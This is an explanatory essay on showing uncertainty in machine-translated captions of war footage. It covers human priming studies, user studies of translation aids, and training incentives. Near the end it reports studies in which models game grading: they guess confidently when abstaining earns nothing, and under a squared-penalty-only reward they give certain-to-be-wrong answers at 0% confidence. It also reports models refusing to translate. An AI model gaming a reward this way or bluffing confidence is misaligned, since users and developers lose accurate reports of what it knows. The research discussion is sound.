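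Software should leave speech untranslated when any translation would be little better than a guess. The Colorado Judicial Branch tells interpreters translating a recording on the spot to inform the court if they can't translate part of it because it is inaudible. Software should likewise show what it has left out and why, which the message about Hebrew on X did not do. An editor who sees "Not translated: speech too faint" can look for another recording, and one who sees "Not translated: dialect not supported" can look for someone who speaks the dialect.

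Abstaining can also become a way to avoid blame. A respondent in Lai's survey described choosing between typing what you think you heard and typing "[indistinct]" to "cover your back" in case you have to defend the transcript in court. Lai warns that translators who write "indistinct" at the slightest doubt may produce work of little use, and notes that the profession has no agreed threshold for how sure a translator must be. A developer who counts wrong words but not missing ones will push software towards abstaining too often as well.

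### Numbers, words and visual marks

A percentage is compact, and a program can sort by it, so it suits an editor deciding which of 50 clips to check first. It works less well for viewers, because "Clinic (60%)" doesn't show the alternative and some viewers will take the figure as a score for the whole sentence. The percentage is also only as reliable as the system's calibration.

Words such as "probably" look friendlier but have no fixed meaning. The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018) reproduces a 2005 note from the American signals intelligence agency about whether "possible" and "probable" still stood for 20% and 80% confidence. By then, the agency's reporting board recommended that writers use such terms in any way they were comfortable with and could defend. An agency with its own style manual and trained readers did not keep a fixed scale, so designers of a caption system can't assume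 that its readers will share one.

"Probably" also makes it unclear whether the doubt comes from the speaker or the translation. If the caption reads "They probably hit the clinic", viewers will assume the woman said "probably". She expressed her own doubt with "I think", and a caption has to keep that separate from uncertainty in the machine translation, as in "I think they hit the [clinic or school]".

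Visual marks add no words to a caption, but most of them already have a meaning. The *Captioning Key* uses italics for off-screen speech, foreign words and emphasis, ellipses for pauses, and parentheses for speakers' names. According to Clevercast's *BBC Subtitling Guidelines*, a summary by a streaming company, "(?)" marks sarcasm in BBC subtitles, so viewers could read "They hit the clinic (?)" as sarcastic. Underlining and colour can disappear when someone copies the text into an article, and some people who tried underlined transcripts in a study by Kuhn and colleagues soon ignored the lines. Square brackets survive copying, and caption users know them from labels such as "[siren screaming]", so they expect the text inside to be something other than speech.

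Professionals have also used letter grades. A list of transcribers' jargon from the same intelligence archive, published by The Intercept, describes marks that follow a single word, as in "Mr. Smith(B%) said". A% means the transcriber is certain, B% means the word is hard to hear but probably right, and C% means the transcriber wrote down the sound of a word found in no reference work. Despite the percent signs, these are categories, and they are useful because B% marks a problem with the sound and C% a problem with the vocabulary. Ordinary viewers would not understand these grades, so they belong in a linked transcript with a key.

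### One invented clip in four versions

In this invented clip, a man films an empty street from a doorway and speaks for four seconds in Levantine Arabic. He says that they came at dawn and took the teachers, and he gives a number, but a car horn covers the end of it. The Arabic words for four and forty begin alike (*arba'a* and *arba'in*), so even a native speaker can't tell which he said. The speech recogniser gives "forty" a probability of 55% and "four" 45%. The rest is clear, but he never says who "they" are, and the translation model fills in "the army".

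| Version | Caption | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | The army came at dawn and took the 40 teachers. | 10 | 3.3 seconds |
| Blanket disclaimer | The same caption, with a standing notice: "Automatic translation. May contain errors." | 10, plus 5 in the notice | 3.3 seconds, plus 1.7 for the notice |
| Over-hedged | Some people [army?] possibly came, perhaps at dawn, and may have taken what are probably teachers [4? 40?]. | 18 | 6 seconds |
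| Specific | They came at dawn and took the [4 or 40] teachers. | 11 | 3.7 seconds |

Anyone who shares the unmarked version accuses the army of abducting 40 people, based on a word the man didn't say and a number that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The disclaimer doesn't help, because it applies equally to "40" and to "dawn", which is clear.

The over-hedged version is also inaccurate. Nothing in the recording casts doubt on "dawn" or "teachers", so there is no basis for "perhaps" and "probably". These words also make an eyewitness who spoke plainly sound unsure of what he saw. At 107 characters, the caption doesn't fit on two lines, and it takes two seconds longer to read than the man took to speak.

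The specific version is one word longer than the unmarked one. Keeping "they" takes no extra room, and "[4 or 40]" marks the one doubtful word where it occurs. There is no time to add "[horn over number]", which would bring the caption to 14 words and 4.7 seconds, unless the man pauses afterwards. The explanation therefore goes in the linked transcript:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | *Ijo el-fajr w akhado el-m'allmin el-arba'[horn]* |
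| English | They came at dawn and took the [4 or 40] teachers. |
| Number | A car horn covers the ending. *Arba'a* is 4 and *arba'in* is 40. Recogniser: 45% and 55%. |
| "They" | Not named in the clip. |
| Dialect assumed | Levantine |
| Checked by | No Arabic speaker yet |

The first line matters most, because it lets any Arabic speaker check the transcript against the sound and the English against the transcript. NAJIT recommends setting out the speaker, the original words and the translation in three columns for the same reason. But more than 70% of the human translators in Lai's survey translated recordings straight into English, so nobody could later tell whether a mistake came from mishearing or mistranslation. Software that chains speech recognition and translation already produces the original-language text, so it only needs to be saved. Carpuat and colleagues add that many people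 already read a source text and its translation side by side, even with a limited grasp of the original language.

NAJIT accepts subtitles on a video shown in court, provided the translator has reviewed them, but says they should not replace the written transcript. Two of its other rules would suit a linked transcript for crisis footage. If a client supplies the speakers' identities, the cover page has to state that they came from someone other than the translator. If the client wants only a draft, the translator has to label it as one and say it is not for use in court.

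NAJIT's rule of thumb is that a full transcript of this kind takes an hour of work for each minute of recording, so a ten-minute video would take a person more than a working day. With the specific caption, an editor can instead ask an Arabic speaker to listen to one second of sound.

### Doubt as a gift to those who deny the footage

An army accused of taking the teachers could point to the brackets and say that even the translators don't know what the man said. McMahon and Fraser (2023), in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings*, report a similar argument before a murder retrial in Australia. The accused asked the court to exclude certain covert recordings, partly on the ground that they were inaudible or unintelligible. An innocent person may have good reason to make this argument, but a guilty party can also make it about a recording that is mostly clear.

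Hiding the doubt can help such a party more than stating it would, as one of Fraser's cases shows. In the late 1990s, the defence in a drug case asked her to transcribe a very poor recording, and she produced a transcript with many gaps. She then reviewed an existing transcript in which "heroin" appeared several times, and found no phonetic evidence for the word. Her evidence helped to obtain a verdict of not guilty. The result troubled her, because she had shown only that nobody said "heroin", and the speakers could still have been discussing drugs. The prosecution had relied on a word that wasn't there, and losing it damaged the rest of the case.

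The same could happen to the video of the teachers. If the unmarked caption spreads and a staff list then shows that the school had only four teachers, the army can call the video a fabrication. Viewers may then stop believing that anyone took the teachers, although that part of the video was clear. If the caption said "[4 or 40]", only the number would be in dispute, and the staff list would settle it and make the man's account more credible.

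This defence works only when the accusation is in the words that can be heard clearly. If the horn had covered the verb, so that the man might have said either that they took the teachers or that they warned them, an honest caption would rightly leave the army with a real argument. The recording alone would not show that anyone was taken, and investigators would need other evidence.

Brackets also don't stop people from quoting selectively. Fraser notes that experts usually state their conclusions cautiously, but barristers may leave out the caution when they sum up. Campaigners may quote "[4 or 40]" as "40" just as readily as the army calls the whole clip unclear. Fraser also warns that a reading isn't right just because nobody can rule it out, so the brackets don't justify claiming the higher number. One expert's account of one trial shows how much harm a single false word can do, but it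 doesn't prove that specific marks generally make genuine footage harder to dismiss.

### Speakers who disappear when software abstains

A system that leaves out every line it is unsure of will omit far more of what dialect speakers say, because speech recognisers make far more errors in dialect than in Standard Arabic. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it omits 5 of every 100 lines in Standard Arabic and 50 of every 100 in a dialect. A government spokesman reads a statement in Standard Arabic into a good microphone, and viewers get nearly all of it in English. People in the street speak dialect over the noise of a generator, and half of what they say appears as "[not translated]". Each omission may be justified, but viewers still read mostly the government's account.

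Carpuat and colleagues note that some schools of translation ethics consider refusing to translate legitimate, for example as a way to challenge an injustice. This differs from software abstaining because it had too little training data, which involves no ethical choice. They also warn that people fail to use machine translation when it could help, and cite interviews with migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States whose daily lives suffered because translation apps did not work well enough.

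A builder can reduce the harm by having the software leave out only the part it can't make out, instead of the whole line. If one word of a warning is unclear, the caption "[one word unclear] go out, the drone is back" still tells viewers about the drone, and the marked gap shows them that they shouldn't take "go out" as advice.

The reason given for a gap should also be accurate. "[Unintelligible]" is false when the woman's neighbours understand her. With "[software does not cover this dialect]", an editor knows whom to ask. Clips with many such gaps should go to the front of the queue for human translation, but a newsroom that sorts by confidence and works from the top down would leave them until last.

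Different readers can also get different versions. An investigator may find a rough translation useful, marked as a draft as NAJIT requires, even if it is too unreliable to show the public. Carpuat and colleagues cite studies in which people understood a text better when they saw the output of two translation tools, so the draft could include a second version. Both versions may still contain the same error, as happened when both tools got Mohammad Deif's name wrong.

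Translating more of a poorly served dialect also means misquoting its speakers more often. The Palestinian worker whose "good morning" was translated as a threat would have been much safer with a blank line. But when a witness has the only recording of an attack, a blank line may mean that nobody abroad ever learns what happened.

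## What readers do with warnings

A mark such as "[4 or 40]" helps only if readers act on it, for example by replaying the clip, holding back a post or asking an Arabic speaker. Researchers have tested parts of this with people listening to police recordings, doctors deciding whether to hand over a translation, and museum visitors following directions. In some of these tests, suggesting a phrase made people hear it, and underlining some words may have made people check the rest less carefully.

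### Hearing a phrase because someone suggested it

In priming, reading a suggested phrase makes a listener hear it. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, tested this on 76 native English speakers, using one minute of a very poor covert recording from a real murder trial. The participants first wrote down what they heard, knowing nothing about the case. In the third quarter of the recording, 93% heard the word "money", but they agreed on almost nothing else (one wrote "money barbeque garden shed").

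Fraser then divided the listeners at random into two groups and gave each a phrase to listen for. She invented one phrase, "Adelaide bank account", because a few syllables in the recording vaguely resembled it. The other, "At the start we made a pact", came from a police transcript and had been crucial to a murder conviction. Research had since shown that this transcription was wrong, but too late to affect the verdict.

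| Phrase | Wrote it before the suggestion | Found it after the suggestion | Wrote it in a second transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide bank account | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 | 24 of 30 |
| At the start we made a pact | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 | 7 of 31 |

The third column combines people who "definitely" heard the phrase in the relevant part of the recording with those who thought they did. These groups numbered 25 and 12 for the invented phrase, and 6 and 5 for the police phrase. The two police phrase groups together make up 28%, although the paper's discussion gives 31%.

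The invented phrase did better because it roughly fitted the sound. Before anyone suggested it, 19 people had already written "bank account". A speech recogniser also picks words that roughly fit the sound, so its mistakes are likely to be persuasive in the same way.

The suggestion also affected what people heard in a part of the recording it didn't refer to. Originally, only 3% of people heard "bank" in the first 15 seconds. Among those who then read "Adelaide bank account" and transcribed the recording again, 37% did. Several said they could hear more now that they knew what the recording was about. One wrong word in a machine transcript may therefore change how a checker hears the lines around it.

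### Corrections, confidence and replays

A false phrase can still influence people after it has been corrected. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, recount the New Zealand case behind two of these experiments. In 1994 a young man phoned to report finding his parents and siblings murdered, and he was later convicted of killing them. While digitising the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard. The retrial went ahead without those four seconds, and the jury found the man not guilty.

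Fraser (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, summarises a study in which 190 people listened to the call and learned about the case in stages. About 30% of those who received the phrase as a suggestion then heard it. Around half of that 30% still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had agreed it was wrong. The other group first encountered the phrase in the account of how the experts had rejected it, and 14% of them heard it anyway. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in the full article of the same title, conclude that a caution from the judge is unlikely to overcome priming. The 14% result means that a caption correction quoting the false line may lead people who never saw the original caption to hear that line.

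Fraser and Kinoshita used the same call to test whether listeners' confidence predicts their accuracy. They played a 15-second extract to 50 students three times, the first time without a hint. For one of the later playings, they told the students that some people heard "I shot the prick". For the other, they suggested "I can't breathe", which is closer to the sound but may also be wrong. Half of the students got the suggestions in the reverse order.

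Nobody heard "I shot the prick" without a hint, but around half accepted it after the suggestion. Nearly all the students who were offered this phrase first and accepted it said they were confident. Many of them had, a few moments earlier, been confident of hearing something else or no words at all, and all but one changed their minds again at the next suggestion. The recording was the same each time, so a researcher could learn very little about its content from their confidence. The question was only whether the man "might have said" the phrase, so some who answered yes may have meant that it was possible.

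Offering a better alternative did not protect the students. Among those who had already accepted or considered "I can't breathe", around half still accepted the false phrase. Hearing the false phrase first may also have made the better one less convincing. Of the 25 students who heard the false phrase first, 17 later accepted the better one, compared with 21 of the 25 who heard the better one first, though a difference of four people is small in groups of this size. Fraser and Kinoshita presented the two readings one after the other, so their experiment did not test a caption that shows both at once.

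Replaying a clip can make listeners more likely to accept false suggestions about what was said. Clements, in *Research Report*, describes an experiment with 182 people and a supposedly enhanced recording from a true-crime documentary. The recording probably contains no speech. Only ten people wrote down any words before receiving a suggestion, and no two of them wrote the same ones. After Clements suggested the documentary's four phrases, majorities of 58% to 70% heard three of them. He then falsely told half of the participants that they were about to hear an enhanced version, and asked the others just to listen again. Both groups became more likely to accept the suggested phrases, and the increase was larger among those who were just asked to listen again. Participants with training in linguistics were no harder to mislead, and were on average more confident in the false phrases.

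These results change the advice to replay a doubtful word. Replaying it is a good check for someone who has not yet read a suggestion, but may only reinforce the suggestion for someone who has.

These recordings were all in English or contained no clear speech, and the suggested phrases were in English too. A viewer who knows no Arabic can't match an English caption to Arabic sounds, except perhaps for names such as "Muhammad". Priming is therefore a greater danger for the Arabic speaker a newsroom asks to approve a machine transcript, who is often the only safeguard.

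### Marks that draw attention away from other errors

For *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson asked 16 people to dictate short paragraphs and then click on the recogniser's mistakes. In half the trials, the program underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence.

| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
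|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors the program visibly underlined, or would have | 81% | 92% |
| Errors it did not visibly underline | 82% | 71% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The loss on other errors was not, so it could be due to chance. If the loss is real, it would explain why underlining made little difference overall, and it would fit with people treating unmarked words as safe. In the editing study by Kuhn and colleagues, highlighting also did not reduce the total number of errors left in the text.

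The test was easier than reading a caption in a foreign language. Participants had just spoken the sentences themselves, so they knew what the text should say. The researchers asked them to be quick as well as accurate, but each participant decided when to finish a paragraph. The recogniser got only 8.5% of words wrong, while error rates on Arabic dialects are several times higher. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that underlining becomes less useful as the error rate rises, because so much of the text is marked that people ignore the lines and check everything.

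Their program could also mark where a word might be missing, which ordinary word scores can't do. For each position in the sentence, it kept a list of competing words that included the option "no word here". If the recogniser chose that option with low confidence, the program showed an underlined blank. In the balcony clip, a blank before "go out" would warn the reader that the woman may have said another word first, such as "don't".

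Deaf and hard-of-hearing people have more experience with captions than most viewers. In two studies, researchers showed 21 and 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants several ways of marking doubtful words in automatic captions of meetings. Participants preferred the unmarked styles they already knew. They worried about recognition errors and were interested in seeing which words were doubtful, but they feared that changes in the look of the text would distract them. These opinions about unfamiliar designs don't show whether the marks helped people understand the speech, but they do support using familiar square brackets rather than new colours or fonts.

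Longer notes also take up more of the screen. *Understanding How Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers Visually Explore Captioned Live TV News* (2023), an eye-tracking study of 19 people, starts from viewers' dissatisfaction with captions that cover other information. In crisis footage, an extra line of explanation could cover a street sign or uniform badge that helps show where the video comes from.

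Marks can also be audible, which matters for dubbed videos and for blind users. In one experiment, software read a transcript aloud and slowed down only where the speech recogniser had low confidence. Listeners were 12% better, in relative terms, at detecting errors than when the software slowed down throughout. A dubbing tool could try the same method, although viewers might mistake the slower speech for the original speaker's hesitation.

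### What people do when they cannot judge a translation

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people in the position of a caption reader. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her Spanish messages with an English machine translation. For each message, they chose which of two pictures showed the place she described.

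Two of the four translations contained errors, and the type of error differed between groups. Some visitors saw awkward English that still suggested the right picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a message about a string instrument. Others saw a fluent error that either made no difference to the choice or suggested the wrong picture. In one message the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten notes.

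Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation as worse than a correct one. They even missed the awkward English, which other English speakers had spotted in a pilot test. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the awkwardness but not the changes of meaning. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Only the 36 visitors with good Spanish recognised every type of error. A reporter who remembers some Arabic from university may not know enough to catch a wrong caption.

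The visitors' confidence in their choices did not fall when the translation was wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew no Spanish relied on bad translations more because they had no way to assess them and nothing else to go on than because they believed them. If that is right, a general warning to be careful won't help much, because it doesn't tell people how to check. A caption reader needs a specific step to take, such as asking a Levantine speaker to listen to one second of the clip.

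After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had been right. Those who had seen a misleading translation were then slightly less willing to use the tool again (2.90 on a five-point scale) than those who had seen a harmless change of meaning (3.00). People who share a wrong caption usually get no such feedback.

### Help with deciding whether to use a translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of help. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant read 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. Half were safe. Participants decided once without help and again with one of these:

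- **Error highlights.** A quality estimation model coloured suspect words in the Spanish text.
- **Written explanation.** A language model described the quality of the translation, with instructions to use fewer than three sentences.
- **Backtranslation.** A program translated the Spanish back into English, so that participants could compare it with the original.
- **Question-and-answer table.** A language model wrote questions about the English sentence and answered them twice, from the original and from the backtranslation. Matching answers were orange and differing ones blue.

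| Help | Right decision with help | Changed a right decision to a wrong one | Stayed with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of help except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The tables beat highlights and explanations, but their lead over backtranslation could be due to chance. Even with the best help, people made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

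Participants rated the written explanations as helpful as backtranslation and the tables, at 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations led people to change a right decision to a wrong one more often than any other kind of help. This over-reliance is a concern for anyone who plans to have a chatbot comment on captions. Ki and colleagues suggest that people do better when they compare two versions for themselves than when a system gives them a verdict.

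Earlier studies of backtranslation seem to disagree. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers write messages for web forms in Czech or Estonian, which they could not read. Participants could reword their English and watch the translation change. Seeing a backtranslation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations. Their confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14). Highlighting suspect words did not help either, which the researchers attribute mainly to the weak model that chose the words.

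Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) got a more favourable result in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. In their study, 65 doctors who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a backtranslation or a quality label indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

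Labels raised the doctors' overall score, which rewarded confident right decisions and penalised confident wrong ones, from 11.2 to 19.6. Backtranslation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, but doctors rejected dangerous errors more often with backtranslation than with labels. When "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" was mistranslated in a way that posed a high risk, 91% of doctors with a backtranslation rejected the translation, compared with 37% of those with a label. For a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%.

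The labels explain much of this. The quality estimation model gave its lowest label to only two of nine translations that bilingual doctors considered a moderate or greater risk. It gave its highest label to another two, so a doctor who followed the labels would have trusted them. The labels' advantage came from good translations, which the doctors with backtranslations judged less well. A backtranslation contains the errors of two translations, so a correct Chinese sentence can look wrong when translated back. Translating back can also correct an error and so hide it.

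Together, the three studies suggest that backtranslation helps people reject a bad translation but not write a better one. Zouhar and colleagues' participants also started with fairly good translations, rated 4.2 out of 5 on average, so there was less for a backtranslation to reveal.

None of this applies directly to someone watching a foreign video with captions, because people in all three studies could read the original but not the translation, while caption viewers can read only the translation. Ki and colleagues point out that backtranslation would not suit these viewers, who could not compare the result with the original. It would suit a Syrian activist who wants to add English captions to her own video and can check whether the backtranslated Arabic matches what she said.

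Highlights may work better on captions than they did in Ki and colleagues' experiment. Participants saw coloured highlights on Spanish words they couldn't read, and rated this the most mentally tiring form of help. An English-speaking viewer can at least understand the marked word in an English caption.

A builder could also adapt the question-and-answer table by taking the two answers from two different transcripts of the same clip:

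| Question | From transcript A | From transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Does she tell them to go out? | Yes | No |
| What did they hit? | The clinic, she thinks | The clinic, she thinks |

A viewer who doesn't know Arabic can see that the instruction is in doubt but the clinic is not. None of these studies tested this version, and it would not flag an error that appears in both transcripts. It also takes too long to read during playback, so it should go beside the linked transcript.

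### How watching war footage differs from these experiments

Help that improved decisions in Ki and colleagues' experiment may go unread on a phone. Participants took a median of 15 minutes for 20 sentences, or about 45 seconds each, while a caption is on screen for a few seconds. They were also reading plain text and had one question to answer, whether the translation was good enough to share. A viewer is watching people run or bleed without being asked that question.

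The experiments also contained far more errors than people usually see. Of the 28 translations that Mehandru and colleagues chose, nine (32%) posed a moderate or greater risk. An earlier study they cite found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Chinese translations of such instructions. People who see fewer errors have less reason to stay alert. Captions of noisy dialect may well contain as many errors as these experiments did, but a viewer who doesn't know the language would rarely find out.

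People who watch footage of a war often already support a side. In the crisis call study, the closest parallel here, participants who said at the start that they did not trust the caller tended to find him guilty at the end. So did those who heard the false confession, although they knew that a jury had acquitted him. Viewers may find it similarly hard to disregard a caption that confirms what they already believe about an army.

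Fraser argues that her participants had better conditions than a jury, because they heard the recording before any suggestion and knew nothing about the case. They also had better conditions than someone checking war footage, who has usually read the post, the caption and the comments before hearing the audio. Investigators have some advantages over the participants, including time, other evidence and a professional reason to be careful, but Clements's results suggest that expertise in language will not by itself protect them from priming.

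### Playing the recording before showing the text

The priming experiments suggest that people who check captions in a language they know should hear the recording before they see the machine's version or read an account of the incident. In practice, the software would play the doubtful passage with the captions hidden, and the checker would type the whole sentence, leaving gaps for anything unclear. The software would save her version before showing its own. She could then revise hers, but the software would keep the original.

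Asking people to write down the whole sentence matters. Of the 24 people who wrote "Adelaide bank account" after Fraser suggested it, 23 wrote only those words, ignoring the syllables before and after. People were also more willing to say they had found a phrase than to write it down. A button labelled "Is this caption correct?" is therefore a poor test.

A transcript can still influence people who listen to the recording first. Everyone in Fraser's experiment had first heard the recording without a suggestion, and all 37 people who then looked for the invented phrase found it. None of these experiments included a comparison group that read the text first, so they don't show how much protection the order gives. The main benefit of listening first is the saved first version, which shows what the checker heard before anyone influenced her. If a second Arabic speaker is available, he should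 also start without seeing a transcript or the first checker's version.

The same rule applies to alternative readings. The public caption can still show "[4 or 40]", but a checker should first hear only the audio and be asked "What number does he say?" If she writes "forty" unprompted, that is some evidence that he said forty, and much stronger evidence than if she had chosen it from a list of two.

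For viewers who don't know the language, a replay button could play the passage with the caption hidden. They would hear the horn and understand why the translator couldn't tell which number the man said. Delaying every caption until after the speech would be a mistake because it would leave people less time to read. Deaf viewers can't use the replay, so they depend on the description of the sound in the linked transcript.

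Systems also need to explain what an unmarked line means. When Ki and colleagues' quality estimation model found nothing suspicious, participants saw the message "AI did not detect any errors", which a hurried reader could take as approval. The linked transcript's entry, "Checked by: No Arabic speaker yet", is more accurate.

When a caption turns out to be wrong, the notice should start with the correct translation, for example "He says the teachers were taken at dawn". The false version should go in a linked record of changes, because some people will need to see it to recognise what they shared.

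## How to train a model to disclose doubt

Most translation software prints one number instead of a caption such as "[4 or 40] teachers", because its developers trained and tested it on producing one complete translation per sentence. Researchers have changed those incentives with some success in question answering and mathematics, but there is much less evidence about translation.

### Why ordinary training favours one fluent answer

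Translation training data usually pairs each source sentence with one human translation, and training raises the probability of that translation's words. If the translator of the clip about the teachers chose "40", that pair does not include "4". If other translators chose "4" in similar cases, the model may learn to divide its probability between the two numbers. But the training data has no captions that give both, so the model still outputs the more likely one.

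Scoring against a single translation can favour even a wrong guess over an honest caption. Suppose a developer counts wrong, missing and added words:

| Caption | Errors if the reference has "40" | Errors if the reference has "4" |
|---|---|---|
| They came at dawn and took the 40 teachers. | 0 | 1 |
| They came at dawn and took the [4 or 40] teachers. | 2 | 2 |

A model also scores lower when it comments on its translation. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) compared seven language models in eight languages and found that several added commentary or refused to translate some texts. Standard scoring penalised them too heavily for this, and the models' ranking changed considerably when the researchers left those texts out. An instruction to "output the translation and nothing else" worked well and makes scoring easier, but it also rules out any note about a second meaning.

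Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who knows no Arabic can see that "[4 or 40]" is clumsier than "40", but can't tell that it is more accurate.

Even strong models tend to remove ambiguity that a translation should keep. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of examples that strong translation models get wrong, includes a Latin prophecy to a soldier. Word for word, it reads "you will go you will return never in war you will die". "Never" can go with returning or with dying, so the soldier either survives or doesn't come home. A translation passes only if it leaves both outcomes open. Most models translated the prophecy into German to mean that he would return and never die in war. The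 sentence is a well-known example of ambiguity, so the models' training data probably included explanations of it.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can't lower a student's score and might raise it. The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They checked ten influential tests, none of them dedicated to translation. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

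In the clip about the teachers, the speech recogniser gives "forty" a 55% chance. On such a test, "40" scores 0.55 points on average and "[number unclear]" scores nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would score better on average than marking the number as unclear. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that always guesses will look better than an equally capable one that discloses doubt.

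Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right:

average score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The caption "40" then averages 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80, so the model should leave a gap. With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer loses one point and "40" averages 0.10, so the model should print it.

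*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how an accuracy score can discourage a useful safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. With this check, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place GPT-5 lower with the check than without it. When the questions included a scoring rule that deducted one point for a wrong answer, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

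When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough.

Some errors begin before any of this grading, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model will answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays incorrectly. Village names and local slang for weapons may be just as rare. Their theory concerns facts rather than translations, but it suggests that clean training data alone won't stop a model from inventing a meaning for an unfamiliar word.

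The exam comparison fits a masked number better than an ambiguous word. Kalai and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that their definition of error does not cover ambiguity that depends on context outside the question. A word with two senses or an unnamed "they" can be ambiguous in this way. "I don't know" would also be a poor caption when the software has narrowed the number down to two possibilities.

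Developers could train a model to disclose doubt by giving partial credit for a caption that includes both readings. For example, a correct single number could earn 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "[4 or 40]" 0.8 if either number is right. If one of the two is certainly right, the model would score best on average by printing a single number only when that number has more than an 80% chance of being right.

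### Why a squared penalty rewards honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to give, with each translation, the probability that it is right. The training penalty is the square of the gap between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the translation is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If a translation has a 70% chance of being right and the model reports a confidence of 70%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the translation is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the model reports 100%, the penalty is 0 when the translation is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30. Reporting 50% gives an average penalty of 0.25, so understating confidence also increases the penalty.

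The same holds for any true probability *p* and stated confidence *q*:

average penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on *q*, the probability the model outputs. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the penalty is smallest when the model outputs the true probability.

The gap must be squared. If the penalty were the plain gap, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

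If the squared penalty is its only incentive, a model can still avoid it by writing a translation that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions and maths problems with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a right answer:

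reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − squared penalty

Under this reward, a model that states its true probability *p* of being correct scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. If "forty" has a 55% chance of being correct and "four" has a 45% chance, they score about 0.30 and 0.20, and deliberate nonsense scores 0. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

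If the penalty is weighted too heavily, nonsense can score higher than an honest attempt. Doubling the penalty makes the average reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of being correct then averages −0.08, while nonsense given with 0% confidence scores 0.

Tan and colleagues saw this happen on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy was 63% on the easiest questions and 21% on the hardest. Doubling the penalty cut these figures to 53% and 10%. The effect ranged from almost none on one set of maths problems to a complete collapse on another. A model that gives up may answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

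A badly weighted penalty could likewise teach a caption model to give up on dialect speakers recorded in noise.

### What this training achieved

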